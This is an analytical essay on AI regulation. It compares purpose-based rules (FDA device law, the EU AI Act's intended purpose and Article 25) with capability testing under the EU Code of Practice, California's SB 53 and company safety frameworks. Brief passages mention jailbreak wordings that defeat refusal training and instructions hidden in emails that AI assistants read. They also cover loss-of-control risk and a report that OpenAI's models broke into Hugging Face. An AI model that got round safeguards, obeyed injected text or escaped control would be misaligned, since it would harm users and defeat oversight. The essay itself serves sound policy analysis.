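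Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means applying safeguards at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. Suppose a company wants safeguards in place before a model can complete 14-hour hacking tasks, but tests it with only 2.5 million tokens. On AISI's figures, the company should apply them when the test shows that the model can complete two-hour tasks. An open-weight model needs a larger buffer, because its developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

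## Laws that classify AI by its declared purpose

Regulators have to decide how to treat a product before anyone knows everything people will do with it, so product law usually starts from what the maker says the product is for. The declared use determines which mistakes matter, and therefore which tests to run. A company that sells a wristband for counting steps has to show little more than that it won't burn the wearer. If the company sells the same wristband for detecting irregular heartbeats, a regulator will want to know how many cases it misses and how many healthy people it wrongly flags.

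A declared use also helps settle who is responsible. A maker who promised that the wristband detects heart trouble is responsible for the cases it misses. If a doctor diagnoses patients with a step counter, most people would blame the doctor. Without a declared use, it would be hard to say whether the maker is responsible for everything buyers try or for none of it. The declaration can serve both functions without predicting everything the product can do.

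### Medical devices in the United States

American law has classified medical products this way for decades. Broadly, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under a rule called 21 CFR 801.4, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, judges the maker's "objective intent", meaning the intent shown by outward evidence rather than the maker's private thoughts. That evidence includes labels, advertisements, statements by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company sells it, so a company can't always escape regulation as a device maker by printing "not for medical use" on the box. A 2021 amendment clarified that a company's knowledge that doctors use its approved device for something else doesn't by itself create a new intended use.

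A general chatbot is hard to classify under this test. It can discuss symptoms and drug doses because it is designed to discuss almost anything, but its maker usually presents it as an assistant for everyday tasks. So far the FDA seems to have given more weight to that presentation. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots fell outside the FDA's purview, although nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study had used a model for mental health. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

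William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA committee that some commercial chatbots generate text that falsely presents them as therapists. If a company's salesperson described a product as a therapist, that would be good evidence that the company intended it for medical use. It is much less clear whether a chatbot's output counts as a statement by the company, which didn't write it and may have tried to prevent it.

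Companies that want to avoid device regulation know which claims to leave out. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that helps clinicians make decisions, both of which can fall outside the device rules. Under the new guidance, makers of wellness products have to avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the head of the FDA presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation, though neither guidance document mentions AI specifically.

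Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many companies limit their tools to administrative work, for example. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that analyses users' data and gives personalised wellness recommendations. The company said the feature didn't need FDA review before launch.

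In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking for views on what to do about generative AI. It suggests rating a function's risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The law firm Hall Render (2026) reports that the FDA lists unclear boundaries of intended use as a risk. Hall Render also points out that general-purpose models can be adapted to health tasks they were not originally developed for.

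The FDA is also considering what it calls a competency-based approach, which RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes as loosely inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. A device might have to pass something like a medical exam, because it has too many possible inputs and outputs to check one by one. The exam would test ability, but only in products that already count as devices because of their intended use. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency left open which generative AI functions are devices at all. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it. Model developers could voluntarily send the FDA information about their models.

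The FDA states that the paper is for discussion only. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. That would mean no longer using declared purpose to decide what to regulate.

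### From purpose to duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI in general. Most of its rules for AI systems depend on four linked provisions.

The chain begins with intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. This definition is narrower than the American one because it refers only to information the provider supplies, not to the product's design or the circumstances of its sale.

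Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use. But the duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk. If a company can foresee that customers will misuse its product for hiring, that doesn't by itself make the product high-risk under Article 3(13).

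Article 6 decides which systems are high-risk, and there are two ways to qualify. One is for AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The other is for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
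- migration
- justice and democratic processes

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example. Most entries in Annex III begin with some version of "AI systems intended to be used", so the provider's description matters here too.

A system on the list can avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Providers make this assessment themselves. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory. A listed system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to assess them automatically, is always high-risk.

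The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that the system complies before selling it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties.

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to someone else in certain cases. The most relevant case here is when a customer or other third party changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk. That party then legally becomes the provider. For example, a bank that turns a writing assistant into a tool for deciding who gets a loan would take on duties that the assistant's developer never had.

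The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and one amendment shows how lawmakers can rely less on the provider's word. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, whatever the provider calls it. A lift maker couldn't avoid the rule by describing its door-closing software as a convenience feature if a fault could crush somebody.

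### A proposal written for systems with a purpose

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, about a year after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. The proposal defined AI as software that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It had no separate rules for systems without a particular purpose. This suited most of the AI then on sale, such as software for recognising faces or scoring loan applications, because buyers and regulators could see what the product was for.

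The EU member states, negotiating in the Council, noticed the gap before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. Their December 2022 position would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. A provider could avoid this by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith. The exclusion wouldn't count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. In June 2023, the European Parliament instead proposed separate duties for the developers of the underlying models.

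That same year, the researchers Claire Boine and David Rolnick criticised the fit between the law and the technology in a paper whose title compares it to forcing a square peg into a round hole. Rules based on a product's purpose are difficult to apply to a product with no particular purpose. If the provider names no purpose, regulators have nothing to check against the list of high-risk uses. If it names every purpose, it has to manage the risks of hiring, policing and exam marking all at once.

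Lawmakers answered part of the criticism. The final text replaced the proposal's reference to human-defined objectives with "explicit or implicit objectives". Lawmakers also added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). But they kept intended purpose as the basis for classifying the systems that companies build on those models, including chatbots. The final Act didn't keep the Council's good-faith test in that form, so it is unclear what happens when a provider sells a chatbot for all uses without mentioning hiring.

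### The Commission's answer for chatbots

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) covers systems that their providers present as "broadly applicable" across many contexts and functions. Under the draft, if the provider doesn't consistently limit how people may use such a system or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given the system's functions and capabilities.

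The Commission considers it insufficient to exclude a use in the terms of service if the provider's examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote that use. The provider should describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

Under this draft, a company that presents its chatbot as good for nearly everything but never mentions hiring would be treated the same as one that advertises its chatbot for hiring. The draft would also make a test that is officially about purpose depend partly on ability, because nobody can judge which uses are feasible without knowing what the system can do.

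A company could challenge the Commission's interpretation. Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified" in the provider's materials, and the company might argue that it can't have specified a use it never mentioned. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Still, Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that disagrees will need to document good reasons.

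According to Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to July 23, 2026, and promised a final version by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have published one by early December, so the wording of paragraph 12 could still change.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

Suppose an employer gives a general chatbot 200 applications for a warehouse job and asks it to rank the best ten. This is a high-risk use, because Annex III covers systems intended for analysing applications and evaluating candidates. The exception for preparatory work is unlikely to apply, because a ranking evaluates each applicant and probably also counts as profiling. But who has which duties depends on how the provider has described the chatbot. The table follows the draft guidelines.

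| The provider's description | Is the chatbot high-risk as sold? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| "For any task at work", with no excluded uses | Yes | The chatbot company |
| The terms forbid recruitment, but an advertisement shows a manager sorting CVs | Yes | The chatbot company |
| Every document and advertisement consistently excludes recruitment and all other high-risk uses | No | The employer, if its use changes the intended purpose |

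Under the first two descriptions, the employer is a deployer. It has to follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, and tell applicants that it is using AI to help make decisions about them. The chatbot company has the harder job of checking the system for risks such as discrimination. Under the second description, the employer may also be breaking its contract, but the chatbot company still has its duties under the Act.

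Under the third description, the employer becomes the provider. It needs a risk-management system and technical documentation for a model it didn't train and can't inspect. Normally the original provider would have to help. The July amendments spell out that this includes handing over documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving the new provider technical access for testing. They also allow fines for companies that don't cooperate. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

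The same exclusion can therefore keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class and free its developer from having to help an employer that ignores it. This is partly fair, because the employer did what the developer had told it not to do. But the duty to check for discrimination then falls on the organisation least able to carry it out. If the chatbot marks down people with career gaps, parents who took time off to raise children will lose out under all three descriptions, but under the third it is much less likely that anyone will have tested for this.

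The employer may not become the provider. Article 25 applies to someone who modifies a system's intended purpose, and it is debatable whether a manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot has modified anything. Building a recruitment tool on top of the chatbot is more clearly a modification. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this. If the manager's use isn't a modification, nobody would have the provider's duties under the third description.

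The employer could also be liable under other laws. EU rules on discrimination and data protection apply to hiring regardless of what software the employer uses or how its maker described it.

### Later deadlines and a shorter form

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Those for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. One reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

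Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. This approach suits conventional products, whose abilities stay much the same until the maker redesigns them, but it is less suited to chatbots. A developer that hasn't changed a chatbot's design could keep its exemption while customers extend what the system can do. In practice, developers update their models so often that few will stay exempt for long.

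The Act also sets up a public database. Providers must register most systems that are high-risk under Annex III, as well as any system listed there that they consider exempt because it poses no significant risk. In both cases, they must state the system's intended purpose. A chatbot whose provider has successfully excluded every high-risk use belongs to neither group, so it need not appear in the database.

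The July amendments shortened the form for exempt systems. The provider still names the condition under which it claims the exemption, but no longer has to summarise its reasons. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it, but a journalist or a rejected applicant will find only the conclusion in the database. People who use the database will learn what companies say their systems are for, but little about what else those systems can do.

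### What a declared purpose is good for

The approach works well for narrow systems. A program built and sold to sort CVs has one important ability, and the provider has declared it. The regulator knows to look for discrimination and unreliable scores, and the provider has strong reason to understand how its product scores candidates. The same goes for a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. In the terms used earlier for scoring a company's goals, recall is high because the declaration leaves out hardly any notable abilities.

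Classifying AI by its declared purpose also assigns responsibility better than a test of ability could. Every good chatbot can rank job applicants, so testing for that ability wouldn't tell a regulator which ones employers use for hiring or who should check the results. The declaration at least identifies a company that is accountable. Article 25 of the EU AI Act extends the same principle to customers, who often decide what a general-purpose model is used for.

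Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would cover some abilities that nobody has declared, because a chatbot sold for everything would count as intended for every use listed in Annex III. That list includes systems intended to influence how people vote. Without paragraph 12, an ordinary chatbot wouldn't fall under this entry, however persuasive it was, as long as its maker never offered it to political campaigns.

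But paragraph 12 can only add uses already listed in Annex III. The annex has no entry for breaking into computers, so Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits wouldn't have made a system high-risk under it, whatever Anthropic had said about the model's purpose. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it, but models' hacking abilities can improve a lot between reviews.

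The approach also rewards careful drafting. If two companies sell equally capable chatbots to the same employers, the one with better-drafted terms of service may have far fewer duties. The draft guidelines make this harder by requiring a company's salespeople to describe the chatbot's limits the same way its terms do. But they require only that consistency. The chatbot doesn't have to refuse when somebody asks it to rank applicants, so a provider could apparently comply in full while knowing that thousands of customers ignore the stated limits.

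Providers will probably write longer lists of excluded uses. Some exclusions will be sincere, and a company that doesn't want its model to choose between job applicants may well train it to decline. Others will mainly move the legal risk to customers. If paragraph 12 survives, a provider of a general chatbot will have to either meet the requirements for every area on the law's list or exclude those areas on paper, which is much cheaper.

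Lawmakers have already avoided this problem for one kind of harm. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended to do this. It also covers any system whose design, training or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has adequate safeguards to prevent it. A provider can't escape the ban by describing its product differently, because the safeguards have to work. According to the recitals, which explain the law's aims, the ban shouldn't stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images.

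This combination of purpose, ability and safeguards would be harder to apply to other uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. Almost everyone agrees that a system should never produce such images without consent, whereas ranking applicants is legal and often useful. An authority can also test an image generator by asking it for forbidden pictures, under legal safeguards. To test whether a chatbot discriminates, the authority would need many realistic job applications and a way to judge whether the rankings are fair.

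### Does a law about uses need to predict abilities?

A defender of the Act could reply that most of this criticism misunderstands what the law is for. It governs uses, and it uses the intended purpose to assign duties, not to forecast what a model will be able to do. A chatbot that could discriminate against job applicants harms nobody until an employer asks it to choose between them, and then there is a use to regulate and an organisation to hold responsible. The evidence on persuasion supports this to some extent, since models that were very persuasive in a direct conversation hardly changed anyone's mind when the subject seldom came up.

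The reply is convincing for most of Annex III. Employers, banks, schools and police forces are easy to find, they generally want to obey the law, and the people they treat unfairly can complain. Much of the harm also builds up over many decisions, which gives a regulator time to notice a bad system and stop it. A provider's declaration is an incomplete guide to what its model can do, but that doesn't matter much here. Stronger duties for employers, for example, might protect job applicants better than any forecast of a chatbot's abilities.

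It is less convincing for an ability such as hacking. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers won't register the use or accept a provider's duties under Article 25, and a single successful attack may do the damage. Courts can punish the criminal afterwards, if the police find them. To prevent the attack, somebody has to know that the model can carry it out before the criminal gets access, and they can't learn that from the model's declared purpose.

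Applying a law about uses still requires some knowledge of what AI can do. The Commission can add a use to Annex III only after somebody has realised that AI makes it possible, and paragraph 12 depends partly on which uses are feasible. The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models is meant to supply some of this knowledge, and the European Parliament's summary describes it as regulating those models "according to their capabilities".

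## Rules that test what a model can do

While EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the most advanced models should be regulated by what they might be able to do. The 24 contributors came from universities and think tanks, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Signing the paper did not commit them to every claim. Their argument rests on three premises: dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly, a model in public use is hard to make safe, and models spread quickly.

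### Why oversight should start before release

Anderljung and colleagues expect surprises partly because particular abilities sometimes improve suddenly. This is their weaker argument, since the way researchers score tests explains some of the jumps. But they also argue that nobody can test a model on every possible task, and that users keep finding new tasks. They quote Dario Amodei, who said that you have to deploy a model "to a million people before you discover some of the things" it can do. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction.

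The second premise is that developers have limited control over what their models do. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the training, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. Developers often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because writing a propaganda leaflet takes the same skill as writing a company newsletter. They also can't design safeguards against abilities they don't know about.

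Models can spread beyond their developers' control. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost very little. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week people had posted copies online in violation of Meta's terms. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 training LLaMA on the output of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT.

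The premises make a much stronger case together than separately. A company can't recall copies of a model that other people hold, so somebody has to test for dangerous abilities before release instead of relying on later fixes. Those tests will miss some abilities and users will add others, so somebody also has to keep looking after release.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine them, base release decisions on the results, and reassess the models when new information appears. Regulators would need information about models in development and the power to enforce standards, perhaps through licences.

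The proposal leaves out narrow models that are dangerous by design, such as one that searches for the most toxic molecules. In such cases, the developer's state of mind makes it much easier to hold them liable. The proposal therefore relies on intent where it is clear, and on tests of ability where a model has no particular purpose.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models are similar. All providers of such models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

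A model belongs to this group if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 120 billion × 15 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold.

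Developers can calculate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

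Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that turns these duties into procedures. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance. The European Parliament notes that only formal standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models.

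The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the company defines measurable levels of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decides which safeguards each level requires. It must leave a safety margin, because its tests may not have revealed everything the model can do and the model may improve later. It must also normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

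The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three weeks after these powers took effect, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

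The AI Office is small for this job. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit. They also worried that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

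In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It also uses a compute threshold but relies more on public disclosure than on inspection.

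| | EU rules for models with systemic risk | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Can a model below the threshold qualify? | Yes, by Commission decision | No |
| Size of company | Any, with simpler procedures for small ones | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
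| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they decide whether a model has abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers choose the thresholds and the tests. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state for models they use internally, which the public may never see.

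SB 53 covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape human control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It doesn't cover persuasion, and its clause on cyberattacks seems to leave out attacks in which a criminal closely directs a model while it writes exploits, though these may be the more likely danger for now.

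New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and is due to take effect in January 2027.

### How company safety frameworks work

SB 53 gives legal force to frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. In a typical framework, the company chooses which categories of risk to track and works out how a model could help someone do serious harm in each. It then sets capability thresholds at the levels where such harm becomes plausible. The company tests every major model, and if a model reaches a threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company adds safeguards or delays the release.

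OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies this procedure to three versions of a model. OpenAI treated all of them as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but found that none reached that level for AI self-improvement. The two strongest versions could find security flaws and write parts of exploits, but they couldn't attack well-protected targets from start to finish on their own. OpenAI therefore rated them below "Critical", its highest level.

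The High rating led to additional safeguards. For those two versions, new monitors read the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive abilities for vetted users. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip to search automatically for ways around the safeguards, and the search continued after release. This supports the premise that models in public use are hard to make safe. The flagship version's new cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, but they also block some harmless requests.

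The company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results, so outside review matters. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

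### A threshold that expectations can trigger

Most thresholds depend on what a model does in tests, but in November 2026 Anthropic declared that its safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress had been met, partly because of what it expected from future models. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

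METR had just spent 11 weeks examining the same question. It reviewed Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and it read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

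The acceleration, however, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. A threshold of 2 lies well inside that range, so the measurements alone couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic was just as unsure in the private version of its August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes that version as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic made its announcement four days later.

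A rule that counts expectations can apply before the evidence is complete, which is useful when progress is fast and measurements lag behind. Disaster isn't necessarily close when such a rule applies. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, even though the models might have crossed what METR called an early warning threshold.

But this kind of trigger can't catch an ability that nobody at the company expects. It also gives the company a lot of freedom over when to announce an expectation. A company might wait because safeguards are expensive, or announce early because investors like to hear about rapid progress. METR could check some of Anthropic's reasoning, but redactions prevented the public from doing the same. If companies gave their forecasts to an independent evaluator in advance, the evaluator could later publish how accurate the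 forecasts were without revealing the details.

### Someone still has to write the list

Intent matters again when people decide what to test. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion shows that a company can drop an ability from its list while models are still getting better at it. A company that signs the EU's Code must assess manipulation anyway, but SB 53 does not require this. Whether anyone has to test for an ability therefore depends on who wrote the list that applies.

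The lists also change slowly. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of sufficiently dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control. The four risks named in the Code are almost exactly the same. This may reflect good foresight, since the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview was of a kind already on the list. It may also mean that experts keep testing for the dangers they thought of first.

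To reduce this problem, the Code requires signatories to look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Their tests must include open-ended ones that could reveal "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". However, the Code requires this testing as a way to better understand risks a company has already identified, so it is more likely to find an unexpected way of hacking than a danger in a field nobody has considered.

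Even a listed ability can be hard to test. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. One limitation stated in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

Compute thresholds don't need to name an ability, but they are a rough guide. They miss small models that learn from a large one's output, as in the Stanford experiment, and they don't count the computing power used to run a model. They also barely reflect gains from post-training, such as the updates that made GPT-4o more persuasive.

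A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. If the largest training runs used 10^25 operations when the AI Act came into force in August 2024, and have since grown fivefold a year, they now use more than 40 times as much. At that rate, they would have reached California's higher threshold in only about 17 months. The leaders of the Code's drafting group had assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would soon qualify. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or consider capabilities as well. Under the Act's recitals, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the threshold is "initial" and should change with the technology.

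Compute is more defensible as a way of deciding who has to run tests. Including an unremarkable model means some extra time and paperwork for its developer. Leaving out a dangerous model is worse, so the Commission's power to add models below the threshold matters.

### "Broad in scope, but shallow in substance"

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, doubt that governments should regulate general-purpose models as such, because the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". People use the same model to choose between job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code. These uses raise different concerns, such as discrimination, unsuitable content, invented legal citations and insecure software. Regulators who write a rule for the model have to ignore the details that make each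 use risky. They are left with technical properties such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but reveal little about most harms.

Their criticism extends to capability tests. A program that predicts whether borrowers will repay has a clear task, so an evaluator can compare its predictions with what borrowers did. A general model has no single task, so evaluators test broad qualities such as reasoning and hope that the scores carry over to real work. Wang and colleagues find that the connection between scores and real work is often tenuous. OpenAI's figures on research tasks support this finding, since agents that excel on benchmarks still failed at many of the jobs researchers gave them.

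They recommend regulating uses and effects, using technical proxies sparingly, and looking at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. For biological weapons, that could mean requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Such a rule would help no matter which model an attacker used, including one that no regulator had tested.

One reply to the charge of shallowness is that compute determines only which developers have duties under EU law, while the substance of those duties comes from the tests and safeguards. The Code calls for specific scenarios, measurable levels of ability and outside evaluators. This reply works well for the four named risks but poorly for discrimination in hiring, which depends on how an employer uses the model.

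Anderljung and colleagues also reply that terrorists and hostile governments won't follow rules about how models are used, so the developer may be the last party in the chain that will obey the law. Wang and colleagues could respond that DNA sellers and software companies will obey it too, and protecting those points would help. But that takes time, and defenders need the warning that testing a model gives them about which new abilities to prepare for.

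The objection therefore holds against trying to cover every harm through rules for models. It is weaker against rules limited to a short list of severe harms where one ability would help many attackers. Even for those harms, the tests have to resemble what an attacker would do, and Wang and colleagues are right that many benchmarks don't.

### What each rule would catch

Existing laws combine several approaches. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a model's intended uses when they release it, and requires the largest developers to also assess its dangerous abilities.

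| Rule | Surprise it would catch | Surprise it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the purpose | A customer uses a product for something its maker excluded | An ability the declaration leaves out |
| Test listed abilities | A known danger arrives earlier or stronger than expected | An ability on nobody's list |
| Search for unlisted abilities | Testers find something before the public does | An ability that needs tools, money or skills the testers lack |
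| Report incidents after release | Users discover an ability and it causes harm | An ability that hasn't yet caused visible harm |
| Update the declaration and tests | The developer changes the model or learns of a new use | A change the developer never hears about |

Testing listed abilities is the best protection against dangers that people already understand. It gives consistent scores that a company can extrapolate, and reaching a set threshold can trigger safeguards automatically. If a regulator could adopt only one of these rules for hacking or biological weapons, it should choose this one.

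A search for unlisted abilities would have had the best chance of finding GPT-3's coding ability before users did. To run one, developers could ask specialists from many fields to spend a few weeks trying whatever interests them with the model. OpenAI already uses a partial substitute, replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a new model before release. In the replay, GPT-5.6 Sol gave disallowed sexual answers in 0.07% of cases, up from 0.05% for its predecessor. This method can reveal changes in how a model handles familiar requests, but not an ability that no user has asked for.

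A regulator could also estimate how many abilities such a search had missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 unlisted abilities, another independently finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, and the teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number would probably be higher, because people with similar training tend to look in the same places. If the two lists hardly overlapped, that would be a clear sign that the search was far from complete.

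Incident reporting can reveal abilities that testers miss, but it is usually required only after harm occurs. The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. If a user finds that a model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous but harms nobody, there is no incident to report. Regulators would learn more if companies also had to report major new abilities that users or researchers discovered. Developers of open-weight models would have less to report, since they can't see most of what people do with downloaded copies.

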